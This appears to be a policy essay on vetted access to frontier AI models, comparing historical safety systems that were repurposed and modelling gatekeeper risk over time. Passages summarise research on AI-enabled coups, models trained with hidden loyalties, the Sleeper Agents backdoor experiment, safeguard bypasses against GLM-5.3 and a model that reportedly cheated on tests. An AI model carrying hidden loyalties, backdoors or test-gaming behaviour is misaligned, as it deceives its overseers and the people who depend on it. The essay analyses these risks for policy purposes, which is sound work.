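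Anthropic's main reason was that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. It also argued that tests had not produced the clear warnings it had hoped would persuade others, that governments had been slow to act and that a company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. It replaced the old pledge with a promise to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a roadmap for improving its safeguards.

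Anthropic's reputation was the main protection for the old pledge. The policy allowed the board to change it after consulting the trust, so the company broke no rule. It also announced the change openly, and outsiders can use the new reports to criticise it. But anyone who had relied on the pledge, perhaps by taking a job at Anthropic or by arguing that the industry could regulate itself, had no way to hold the company to it.

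Critics can call this a loss of nerve under commercial pressure, but the company's reasoning is also what one would expect from people who sincerely fear careless rivals. This is a problem for judging companies by their intent, because if Anthropic's motive never changed, a sincere motive did not guarantee that it would keep a particular promise. The argument about rivals could also justify different decisions about access. Anthropic might open a restricted model to everyone because a competitor had already opened its own, or keep it for a few rich clients because it needed the revenue to stay ahead of that competitor.

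Anthropic still reasons this way. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down unless the whole industry does. NDTV's columnist complains that a company can always use its rivals to justify going faster.

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, it went further than its new rules required. But an organisation cannot rely on voluntary good conduct to predict whether it will have access next year.

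### Insiders and unauthorised use

An insider is someone who has legitimate access to a developer's or approved user's systems and goes beyond what that access allows. Developers try to prevent this with separate accounts, activity logs, and rules that require a second person to approve important changes, but these protections have failed several times.

In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, somebody had posted a link to the model's parameters on the message board 4chan. Meta could not recall the copies, so it could no longer effectively restrict who used LLaMA.

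Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a small group in a private online forum had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, partly through a person who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating. The group apparently used the model without obtaining its parameters, so Anthropic, unlike Meta, could still shut them out. Even so, the report suggests that people outside the roughly 50 listed organisations could use the model.

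An insider can also change how a model behaves. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, started raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to xAI, somebody had altered the chatbot's standing instructions without authorisation and evaded the usual review. Users noticed within hours because the change was crude. They would have been much less likely to notice if the model had given slightly worse security advice to one company's competitors.

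### The argument of "AI-Enabled Coups"

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider what an insider or a leader could do with AI systems much more capable than today's. They start from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, officials and technicians, and any of them may refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group could seize power without needing the people who might have stopped it.

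Rulers have always depended on people willing to fight for them, run their offices and pay taxes. In Hyperdimensional's *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball, a former administration official who now works at OpenAI, warns that rulers may not need those people's consent if machines do the fighting and the paperwork, and data centres produce the wealth.

Davidson and his colleagues argue that exclusive access makes this worse. Courts, rival companies, the opposition and other parts of government can resist a group more easily if they have AI of similar quality. If only one group has the best systems for planning, hacking and designing weapons, its opponents may not even detect what it is doing. An access restriction can have this effect even if its motive is unselfish. Access is most exclusive when a system is used only inside the company that developed it, and Anthropic's staff had Mythos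 Preview for six weeks before the first partners were announced.

Today's leads are probably too short to give any AI company unprecedented power. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other. She still thinks the leading company could gain such power, particularly if AI greatly speeds up AI research, because a lead of a few months could then be worth far more.

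Davidson and his colleagues also worry about hidden loyalties. Somebody who helps to build a model could train it to serve them secretly while behaving normally in tests. As developers leave more of their research to AI, such a model could pass this loyalty on to its successors. A government might later put one of those successors in charge of weapons or administration. The conspirator would not need to control the company, or even still work there.

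No public evidence shows that anyone has built a hidden loyalty of this kind into a frontier model. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) showed that simpler hidden behaviour is possible by training models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can pass ordinary tests and still behave differently later. However, because the researchers planted the behaviour and knew what would trigger it, the experiment does not show that a model could pursue somebody's interests over many years without being caught.

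Access restrictions make it harder for outsiders to steal or tamper with a model, but they also let fewer outsiders examine it. *AI-Enabled Coups* therefore recommends that developers share powerful capabilities with several independent institutions and let auditors look for hidden loyalties. It does not recommend giving everyone the most dangerous tools, which could help a small group attack a government from outside.

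### Forethought's estimates

In November 2026 Forethought, the research organisation that published *AI-Enabled Coups*, also published one author's estimates in *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026). The paper gives a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Someone who thought there was only a 50% chance of both assumptions holding would put this danger at about 12%, before adding any risk from other scenarios.

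Heads of government account for most of the 23%. In the two likeliest routes, an autocratic state pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI, or an elected leader teams up with one of the top AI companies. Routes involving a company leader but apparently no head of government add up to about 8%. The author considers them less likely because a government would probably notice a company on its territory gaining too much power, and could step in.

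Other people are less confident that governments could do this. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes 26 tabletop games in which former officials, business leaders and researchers worked through imagined AI crises. Players repeatedly worried that a few companies could resist oversight and capture the political process. The games show what informed people fear after two hours with a scenario, but we can't use them to estimate how often companies would succeed in doing this.

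The Forethought figures are also judgements, and their ranges are wide. They combine the author's gut estimates with a simple model built on more detailed gut estimates. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects to similar numbers about human extinction because no validated method produces them. The same objection applies here, since there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. The author's reasons are more useful than the percentages because people can check whether a government has the means to stop a company.

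If those reasons are right, a government's involvement in an access list may be a risk as well as a safeguard against the company. The government may be the only institution strong enough to stop a developer's leader from seizing power, but a developer's refusal to cooperate may be what stops a head of government from doing the same. Each can check the other only while they remain independent. If the company needs officials to approve its customers and the officials need its models, both have reasons to avoid confronting each other.

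## Earlier safety systems that were put to other uses, and some that were not

Access lists for frontier models are only months old, so nobody can yet say what later owners or officials usually do with them. In four well-documented cases, people used an older protective system, or part of one, for a purpose other than the one that had justified it. In two other cases this did not happen. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) relaxed its rules on gene-splicing as the danger came to look smaller, and Apple dropped its photo-scanning plan before launch.

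| System | Original purpose | Part reused | Who reused it | What made reuse cheap | What stopped or limited it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wiretapping software, Vodafone Greece | Taps under a court warrant | The function that copies calls | Unknown intruders | The function was already on the network | An accidental fault exposed the intruders |
| Cleanfeed, UK | Blocking child abuse images | The filter | Film studios, through a court | About £5,000 to start and £100 per update | A court has to approve each new order |
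| Restricted drug distribution, US | Controlling high-risk medicines | The limit on who may buy | Brand-name drug makers | A safety rule offered a ready reason to refuse | A right to sue, from 2019 |
| Copyright access controls, US | Preventing digital piracy | The legal ban on bypassing software locks | Makers of printers and garage-door openers | A small program inside a product was enough to start a lawsuit | Two appeals courts, in 2004 |
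| Recombinant DNA guidelines, US | Containing hazardous experiments | None | Nobody | Does not apply | NIH relaxed the rules in steps |
| Photo scanning, Apple | Finding known child abuse images | None | Nobody | A different list of images would have been enough | Apple dropped the plan |

### Wiretapping software at Vodafone Greece

Phone companies need a way to tap calls because courts order taps. In Greece, as in most countries, a law enforcement official takes a warrant to the phone company, whose equipment then copies the suspect's calls to a police line. In 2004 somebody used this function to spy on the Greek government. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs the events from parliamentary testimony and technical records. Intruders planted software at four of Vodafone Greece's exchanges and tapped about 100 phones. Their targets included the prime minister, the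 ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens and peace activists.

Vodafone's network already contained part of a wiretapping system, so the intruders did not have to build one. Ericsson, the Swedish company that made the equipment, supplied one program that copied calls and sold another that recorded each authorised request. An auditor could compare those requests with the taps running and find any taps that nobody had approved. Vodafone had received the copying program in an upgrade in early 2003 but had not bought the other, so it could tap its customers' calls but lacked the records that would have made misuse easier to notice. The Greek decree that set out procedures for lawful taps took effect only in March 2005, the same week Vodafone removed the intruders' software.

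None of Vodafone's safeguards caught the intruders. In January 2005 the intruders updated their software and accidentally stopped some text messages from arriving, which led Ericsson to investigate. Vodafone then removed the intruders' software straight away, which probably warned them, and later lost access logs and visitor books that might have identified them. The Greek authority for communications privacy fined Vodafone €76 million. When Prevelakis and Spinellis published their account in 2007, nobody knew who the intruders were or whether an employee had helped them.

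On his blog, Spinellis reports that fellow security researcher Matt Blaze saw the affair as evidence that wiretapping functions built into a network become inviting targets for abuse. Steven Bellovin, another security researcher, made the same point but stressed logs and procedures. Blaze's argument favours leaving such functions out wherever the law allows, while Bellovin's emphasis is more useful to a company that has to keep them.

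A 1994 law requires American carriers to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several carriers and might have reached the systems that handle these taps. A month later the FBI and CISA confirmed that the hackers had copied some information covered by court orders. Their statement did not say that the hackers had started any taps, so the parallel with Athens is incomplete. But a foreign spy can learn a great deal from seeing whom the police are watching, even without starting new taps.

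### Cleanfeed and the film studios

BT, Britain's largest internet provider, voluntarily introduced the Cleanfeed filter in 2004 to keep its customers from reaching images of child abuse. The filter used a list of addresses from a charity, the Internet Watch Foundation. Some people already expected copyright owners to want the filter too. According to McIntyre (2011), in *Newzbin2*, a BT director answered that if the pressure to extend Cleanfeed became too great, the company "would simply cancel the project". The director also thought that copyright owners were unlikely to choose BT as a defendant.

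In 2010, six film studios asked the High Court to make BT block a website almost identical to Newzbin. They had won a case against Newzbin for large-scale copyright infringement, but the new site had then appeared at the same address, and its operators were unknown and apparently abroad. A film industry representative explained that the studios chose BT because it was the largest internet provider and already had the blocking technology. SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011) reports that the studios regarded this as a test case and planned to seek similar orders against the other large providers.

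BT lost in July 2011. According to a digest of the judgment, *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp and Others v British Telecommunications Plc*, the court reasoned that BT had proclaimed it could prevent other abuse of its systems, so it could not now deny it. Mr Justice Arnold wrote that the studios were asking only for "an existing technical solution which BT already employs for a different purpose". McIntyre thinks Cleanfeed deprived BT of two possible defences: that the law gave no clear basis for a blocking system, and that BT could not know what the order required of it.

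The final order, which SCL's *Newzbin Block* (2011) reproduces, gave BT 14 days to block Newzbin2 and accepted the use of Cleanfeed as compliance. It also let BT suspend Cleanfeed temporarily if the studios consented in writing. Seven years earlier, BT had said that it could cancel the filter itself. The cost of blocking was trivial for a company of BT's size. *Court Gives UK ISP BT 14 Days to Block the Newzbin2 Piracy* (MarkJ, 2011) gives BT's estimate of £5,000 for the first block and £100 for each later notification of an address.

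After the BT case, providers stopped opposing blocking orders, so judges granted most of them without a hearing, as Arnold (2014) recalled in *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors*. In the same judgment, he extended blocking to websites that sold counterfeit watches, jewellery and pens. Parliament had expressly authorised blocking orders for copyright but not for trade marks, so he relied on the court's general power to grant injunctions. By 2018, courts had made another 17 copyright orders against BT and other large providers, according to Sumption (2018) in *Cartier International AG and others v British Telecommunications Plc and another*. The providers objected to paying for each new block, but they did not ask the brand owners to pay for the blocking equipment, because they would have needed most of it anyway to block abuse images or offer parental controls.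 The Supreme Court agreed and made the brand owners cover the cost of each block, as UKSCBlog's *New Judgment* (2018) reports.

Cleanfeed probably made the first order easier to get, but it was not the only cause. The copyright statute already gave courts the power to make such orders, and the studios had good reason to seek one even without a filter. BT lost the ability to decide what its own filter was for, but the new use was not clearly an abuse. A judge heard BT's objections in public, and the site's operators had no right to distribute the films. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, objected that blocking would not work, and Newzbin2's operators soon released software for getting around it.

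### Restricted drugs and missing samples

Drug makers found a commercial use for a safety rule without needing a court. A 2007 law lets the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) require safety programmes for high-risk medicines. The strictest programmes may certify doctors and pharmacies, monitor patients or limit who can buy the drug. Thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, is an obvious candidate for these controls.

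A company that wants to sell a cheaper generic version of a drug needs samples of the original to test whether the two are equivalent. It can normally buy them from a wholesaler, but if distribution is restricted, it may have to ask the brand-name maker, which stands to lose sales to the generic. *The CREATES Act of 2019 and Lowering Drug Prices* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) describes complaints that some makers cited the safety programmes as a reason to refuse to supply samples, or used them to prolong negotiations. Other makers imposed similar restrictions that no FDA programme required.

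Congress foresaw the problem, and the 2007 law barred makers from using the safety programmes to block or delay generic drugs, but it provided no way to enforce the ban. An early version of the bill would have required makers to supply samples, but Congress removed that provision. The FDA later wrote letters confirming that a generic company's testing plan was safe enough and that selling the company samples would not break the rules. Generic companies told the Congressional Research Service (2016) that some makers still refused after receiving these letters.

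According to testimony to Congress reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the FDA said it had received about 100 inquiries about misuse of the programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* cites an estimate that these and other restricted distribution programmes cost the United States $5.4 billion a year. Antitrust law offered little help, because even a monopolist usually has no duty to supply a competitor. By March 2019, two lawsuits over samples had each gone unresolved for more than four years.

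The CREATES Act, which became law on 20 December 2019, gave generic developers the right to sue a drug maker that does not sell them samples promptly and on commercially reasonable terms (Covington, *CREATES Act Becomes Law*, 2020). A developer that wants samples of a drug under one of the strictest safety programmes must still get FDA's authorisation first (FDA, *Access to Product Samples*). If the developer then wins in court, the judge orders the sale, awards legal costs and may add a penalty.

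Citeline's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline* reports that the agency had issued 60 authorisations and denied only two. This suggests that safety seldom required makers to withhold samples, although developers presumably applied only when they expected to meet the conditions. The trade publication Pink Sheet adds that the generic maker Teva dropped the first lawsuit under the act once Amicus Therapeutics agreed to supply its drug for Fabry disease, a rare genetic disorder. Congress had first told makers not to withhold samples twelve years earlier.

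### Printer cartridges and garage doors

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans the sale of tools for bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted works. Its supporters mainly wanted to stop the piracy of music and films, so it protected property rather than safety. But companies whose products had little to do with piracy soon used it against their competitors, as happened with the drug programmes.

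Lexmark sold some toner cartridges at a discount on condition that customers used them once and returned them. Its printers checked each cartridge and rejected any that failed. Static Control Components sold a chip that passed the check, which let other companies refill the cartridges and sell them. Lexmark sued, and in 2003 a federal court ordered Static Control to stop selling the chip. Jeweler (2004), in *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering*, explains why an appeals court lifted that order a year later. The judges doubted that copyright protected the short program on Lexmark's cartridges at all. They also said that Lexmark might well lose cartridge sales, but that copyright law does not protect that sort of market.

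Chamberlain made garage-door openers that used a changing code, and Skylink sold a universal remote that opened the doors without it. Chamberlain argued that bypassing the code was illegal in itself. It did not accuse Skylink of infringing its copyright because, as Jenner & Block's *Federal Circuit Addresses Controversial Issue in DMCA* notes, Skylink had not copied any of its software. The appeals court rejected Chamberlain's argument. Patently-O's *Chamberlain Group v. Skylink Technologies* (2004) summarizes the holding: a claimant must show a reasonable relationship between the bypassing and a right that copyright protects. EFF, a digital rights group, reports that the court worried Chamberlain's reading of the law would let copyright owners prohibit fair uses even when nobody feared an unfair one.

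Putting a small program into a product costs very little, so many other manufacturers could have tried the same thing. In a separate opinion in the Lexmark case, Judge Merritt worried that the next company would write a longer and more creative program. Scrivener's Error (2004), a legal blog, quotes the judge's warning that companies must not "create monopolies of manufactured goods for themselves just by tweaking the facts". The courts asked what the ban was for and refused to enforce it outside that purpose, without needing to repeal it or find out what Lexmark's managers had wanted.

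### The NIH rules on recombinant DNA

In 1974 a group of biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments that joined DNA from different species, because they feared creating a dangerous microbe by accident. Two years later NIH published guidelines that prohibited some experiments and ranked the rest by risk. Riskier work required more secure laboratories and strains of bacteria that had been weakened so they could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines bound only institutions that received NIH money, though many companies followed them voluntarily.

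Experts soon concluded that the bacteria most laboratories used were much less dangerous than they had feared. NIH began to loosen the guidelines at the end of 1978 and did so repeatedly over the next few years, until most experiments no longer needed its advance approval. NIH relaxed the restriction as the evidence for it weakened, as one would hope a gatekeeper with a sincere motive would do.

Incentives and the form of the rules, as well as good character, probably helped keep the NIH guidelines from being put to other uses. The scientists who advised NIH on the guidelines also had to follow them, so they were held back by any excessive caution. Nobody could sell exclusive access to a permitted experiment. The rules also applied to kinds of experiment rather than to named laboratories, which would have made it awkward to shut out a particular rival. However, scientists who wanted to get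 on with their work might play down the danger. The government responded in 1978 by adding more members from outside the field to NIH's advisory committee.

In the 1980s the committee also began to review plans for gene therapy, in which doctors alter a patient's genes, and it remained involved until NIH ended its review of individual trials in 2019. This extended the committee's original purpose, because it was still considering the hazards of altered DNA. But it shows that a safety body can continue after the fear that led to its creation has faded, without anybody having captured it.

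### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos against a database of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff would examine the matching images and report the account if the matches were correct. The phones would compare the photos using a kind of digital fingerprint, so Apple would not have had to look at anybody's other photos.

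Critics objected that a phone would search for whatever was in the database. A government could have asked Apple to add pictures of a banned demonstration, and the software would have worked just as well. More than 90 civil-society organisations urged Apple to abandon the plan. The company replied that it would refuse such demands and use only fingerprints that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied.

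The second safeguard was better than the first, because a company can refuse an official's request but may have to obey a law or a court order. BT had also said that it would resist pressure to extend its filter, but a court overruled it in 2011. Apple paused its plan within a month and dropped it in December 2022. In a letter to a child-safety group the following year, it gave the risk of reuse as one of its reasons and argued that scanning for one kind of content could open the way to mass surveillance.

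Apple avoided the risk by dropping the system, but it also gave up the benefit. The group that received the letter thought Apple was failing to detect abuse that it could have found. Because the system never ran, nobody knows whether any government would have demanded other uses, or whether the two-country rule would have prevented them.

### What separates the two groups

Motive does not distinguish the systems that were put to other uses from those that were not. BT and Apple both wanted to block images of child abuse. The FDA was as sincere about dangerous medicines as NIH was about dangerous microbes. Whoever designed the wiretapping software for Ericsson presumably expected the police to get a warrant before using it.

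The parts that were reused could all serve more than one purpose. A program that copies calls can copy the prime minister's as easily as a drug dealer's, and a filter that blocks one address can block another. By contrast, much of what NIH required, such as sealed cabinets and weakened bacteria, has little use beyond containing microbes. Apple's scanner, like Cleanfeed, could have been put to other uses, and the only reason it wasn't is that Apple never put it into service.

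In each of the four reused systems, someone other than the original beneficiaries also stood to gain. Film studios wanted fewer pirated films, and brand-name drug makers wanted less competition. Few people outside biology had a similar use for the NIH guidelines. This difference is harder to act on, because designers cannot easily foresee who will want their system in ten years, and they may underestimate even the people they do foresee, as the BT director did.

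BT's intention to cancel Cleanfeed, the 2007 ban that nobody could enforce, and the FDA's letters to drug makers all failed to limit reuse. The CREATES Act worked better because it let excluded companies sue. Static Control and Skylink also won because they could argue their cases in court. In Athens, the people under surveillance did not know about the taps, so a right to sue would have been worthless without records and somebody to inspect them.

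These six cases cannot show how often safety systems are repurposed. The count is four out of six because people interested in the subject remember systems that were repurposed, and a different selection could have produced one in six or all six. Thousands of safety systems work for decades without anyone writing about them. Most phone networks can tap calls, and Prevelakis and Spinellis describe major break-ins as exceedingly uncommon. But a faulty update exposed the Greek taps by chance, and more careful intruders elsewhere may have left no trace. The cases can show how repurposing happens and what has sometimes stopped it, but not how likely it is at any particular AI company.

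### How far the comparison extends to AI models

Safety classifiers are the closest counterpart to Cleanfeed. A developer that has built one can quickly train it to block another subject. In June 2026, Anthropic produced a new classifier in less than three weeks to satisfy the government. Its purpose was still safety, so this was not repurposing. But a court or an official who wanted something else blocked could now point out, as the studios did, that the company already has the technology. Anthropic could not rely on cancelling the system to avoid such a demand, because it needs the classifiers to sell Fable 5 to the public.

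Lists of approved users are more like the drug programmes, because the gatekeeper can cite safety as a respectable reason to refuse an applicant. The FDA's authorisations suggest that an outside body can often test that reason by assessing for itself whether the applicant is safe. If the applicant is found safe, the gatekeeper no longer has a safety reason to refuse.

The drug comparison fails when the applicant wants to make a copy. American law encourages generic drugs, and a generic version of a high-risk medicine must have a comparable safety programme. No such law applies to AI models, and a rival that copied Mythos 5 might sell the copy without any safeguards. A duty to supply competitors would therefore need much stricter conditions for models than for medicines. Rivals also need access less, since a developer with enough money can train its own powerful model, whereas a generic company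 cannot complete its tests without the original drug.

BT gained nothing from being able to block a website. An AI developer can use the capability it denies to others, so it has more reason to keep a restriction in place. In that respect it is closer to Lexmark, which made both the printers and the cartridges.

The hopeful example of the NIH guidelines may also be less relevant here. Biologists spent several years studying much the same bacteria and techniques, and found that the risk was smaller than they had feared. By contrast, independent tests confirmed Mythos Preview's hacking skill. Repairing software flaws makes an existing model less dangerous, but developers release a stronger one within months, and the evidence about the old model may not apply to it. Restrictions on frontier models could therefore continue indefinitely, even if the restriction on any one model properly expires.

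The largest difference is time. Static Control waited more than a year to have the order against it lifted, and generic drug makers waited twelve years for an effective law. Anthropic expected its rivals to catch up with Mythos Preview in six to twelve months. The model could already be obsolete by the time a security firm wrongly refused access to it won its case.

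## How the value of a good motive changes with time

The longer a restriction lasts, the more likely it is that control over it will change hands. People who judge restrictions by motive could therefore be right about short ones, and people who judge by structure could be right about long ones. Simple arithmetic shows when motive matters more and when structure does.

### The chance that control ends up in the wrong hands

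Let q be the chance that the present gatekeeper would abuse its control over access. Let h be the yearly chance that control passes to somebody who would, whether through a sale, a change of leaders, an insider or a government. The chance P that such a person has control at some point within T years is

P = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − h)^T

The formula subtracts the chance that nothing goes wrong from 1. Nothing goes wrong if the present gatekeeper is honest, with probability 1 − q, and control stays out of bad hands every year, with probability 1 − h in each year.

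Suppose h is 3%, and compare a trusted gatekeeper, whose q is 2%, with a doubtful one, whose q is 30%. These numbers, like all values of q, h and e below, are invented for illustration. After one year, P is about 5% for the trusted gatekeeper and 32% for the doubtful one. After ten years, it is about 28% and 48%. The doubtful gatekeeper is more than six times as risky over one year but less than twice as risky over ten.

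This happens because the trusted gatekeeper's own 2% stays the same while the risk from its successors grows. With these numbers, the successors become the larger danger after eight months. Even if q were zero, P would reach 26% after ten years. The good motive still has some value by then, because the risk with the trusted gatekeeper is about 20 percentage points lower than with the doubtful one, but most of the trusted gatekeeper's risk comes from its successors.

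A good motive also does not make extending a restriction safer. A second year adds nearly 3 percentage points to the trusted gatekeeper's P but only 2 to the doubtful one's, because the doubtful gatekeeper's control is more likely to be in bad hands already. Someone who trusts Anthropic completely therefore has at least as much reason as a sceptic to ask what another year would achieve.

### What design changes

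In the arithmetic so far, anyone who wants to abuse a restriction can do so. Let e be the chance that such a person succeeds. The chance of actual abuse is then e × P. If a gatekeeper can remove any user without giving a reason, e is close to 100%. Suppose an independent panel that the gatekeeper cannot dismiss would reduce e to 25%.

| Gatekeeper | Design | Abuse within one year | Abuse within ten years |
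| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted | No checks (e = 100%) | 5% | 28% |
| Doubtful | No checks (e = 100%) | 32% | 48% |
| Trusted | Independent panel (e = 25%) | 1% | 7% |
| Doubtful | Independent panel (e = 25%) | 8% | 12% |

A trusted gatekeeper without a panel is safer than a doubtful one with a panel over one year, but more than twice as dangerous over ten. The two are equally risky after a little over two years. In an emergency that will last a few months, it may therefore be reasonable to let an honest company start work before anyone has set up a panel, but it would be a mistake to leave things that way for years. An automatic expiry date reduces the risk differently, by limiting the time, T.

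### How long the safety benefit lasts

A restriction protects people only while attackers cannot get the same capability elsewhere. How long that lasts depends on how quickly other developers catch up, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to measure.

In AISI's April test on a simulated corporate network, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on technology that controls physical equipment. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts, up from three in April, and Cooling Tower in three of ten. By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched the April result on the first simulation.

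The benefit largely ends when an open-weight model of equal skill is released. A second company's closed model does not necessarily end it, because that company can also screen its users. To estimate how long open models take to catch up, AISI finds the closed model that an open one matches and counts the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June, was about as good at short hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, released in February. In simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considered the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than short tasks.

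The general lag seems to be similar. In May, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models released since January trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

AISI warned that its estimate did not predict how soon an open model would match the unusually large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July, test results for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, suggested that this might take longer. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model on 41 flaws in the software that runs scripts in Chrome. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never turned a flaw into full control of the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

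The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation. A US official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model. Since Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, those answers would contain little about hacking. If this is right, a restriction can lengthen the lag it relies on.

The gap did not last, however. On 14 August, just over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that when Anthropic tested both models on the same set of Chrome flaws, GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic's tests have some outside support, which they need because the company has a commercial interest in warning people about open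 rivals. CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that it completed multistage attacks in tests by the company Irregular.

### Weighing the benefit against the risk

If Mythos Preview's lead over open models was about five months, P over that period would be 3% for the trusted gatekeeper and 31% for the doubtful one. Motive accounts for nearly all of this difference because control has so little time to change hands.

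The gatekeeper's motive can decide whether a restriction is worth having. Suppose that withholding a model prevents 10 units of harm a year until attackers get an equivalent, and that an abuse of control would cause 50 units. If an equivalent appears after five months, the restriction prevents about 4 units in total. Without any checks, the expected harm from abuse over those months is less than 2 units with the trusted gatekeeper and about 15 with the doubtful one, so only the trusted gatekeeper's restriction does more good than harm. But if the trusted gatekeeper keeps the restriction for ten years, the expected harm from abuse rises to about 14 units, while the benefit stays at about 4.

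A much shorter restriction has the opposite problem. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. With h at 3%, the chance that control would pass to an abuser in that time is about one in a thousand, but the outside world would also have very little time to repair anything.

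The calculation changes again if a developer moves its list of approved users to each new model. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for attackers. The two OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the typical cost of a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra at $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a configuration mistake made the attack easier. Even so, these models would give attackers a new capability, so restricting them has a benefit of its own.

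If each new model renewed the benefit in this way for ten years, the restrictions in the invented example would prevent up to 100 units of harm, far more than the 14 expected from abuse. A permanent system of vetted access could therefore be justified. But T would then be the age of the system, not of its newest model, so the founders' motives would matter less each year and the checks more. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program should be judged on that longer timescale because it is a standing scheme.

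### Restriction and resilience

Restricting access to Mythos Preview gave defenders time. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by researchers at Anthropic, reports that members of Project Glasswing used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable.

Supporters of restriction can add that a developer can lift a restriction at any time but cannot recall published weights. AISI notes that users can strip out the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the simulated tests that Fasano and colleagues ran. Being unable to recall the weights is a good reason to wait while the evidence about a model is still poor. It becomes a weaker reason once somebody else has published an equally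 capable model, because restricting the older model no longer keeps the capability from anyone determined to have it.

Finding a flaw first also helps only if people install the fix. Kumari describes a test in which a smaller version of GLM-5.3 received public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. It combined them into a working attack in eight hours, which cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a person's attention. People who are slow to update could therefore be worse off for a while after a flaw becomes public.

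Critics of restriction think society should rely more on resilience, meaning its ability to withstand and recover from misuse. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, argues that developers are one of many barriers to misuse. Security companies fix vulnerabilities, banks block suspicious payments, and suppliers control the ingredients of dangerous weapons. He would restrict a model only if its risks were unacceptable and no less burdensome measure could reduce them. He worries that broader restrictions would leave a few companies renting essential technology to everyone else, which he calls "digital feudalism".

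Brooks admits that it may be impossible to withdraw an open model whose dangers emerge after release. When he wrote in August 2025, he could still claim that the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages, but AISI's results since April make that claim hard to defend for hacking. His point about shared defence still holds, and the other barriers matter more when a model is more dangerous.

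Another objection is that restriction may move the danger somewhere less visible. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that people who cannot use supervised services turn to unsupervised ones. He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. Gomes expects less of this where people have a legitimate alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored service. He would prefer to let models circulate widely and build checks into the chips that run them, though he recognises that older hardware would be an obstacle.

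The survey concerns office workers, so it has little bearing on criminals, who would look for an unsupervised model anyway. It is more relevant to the honest applicants a gatekeeper turns away. A security firm that fails to get into Project Glasswing can download GLM-5.3, and then nobody will notice if an employee misuses the model. This is a safety argument for admitting low-risk applicants quickly, separate from the question of what they are owed.

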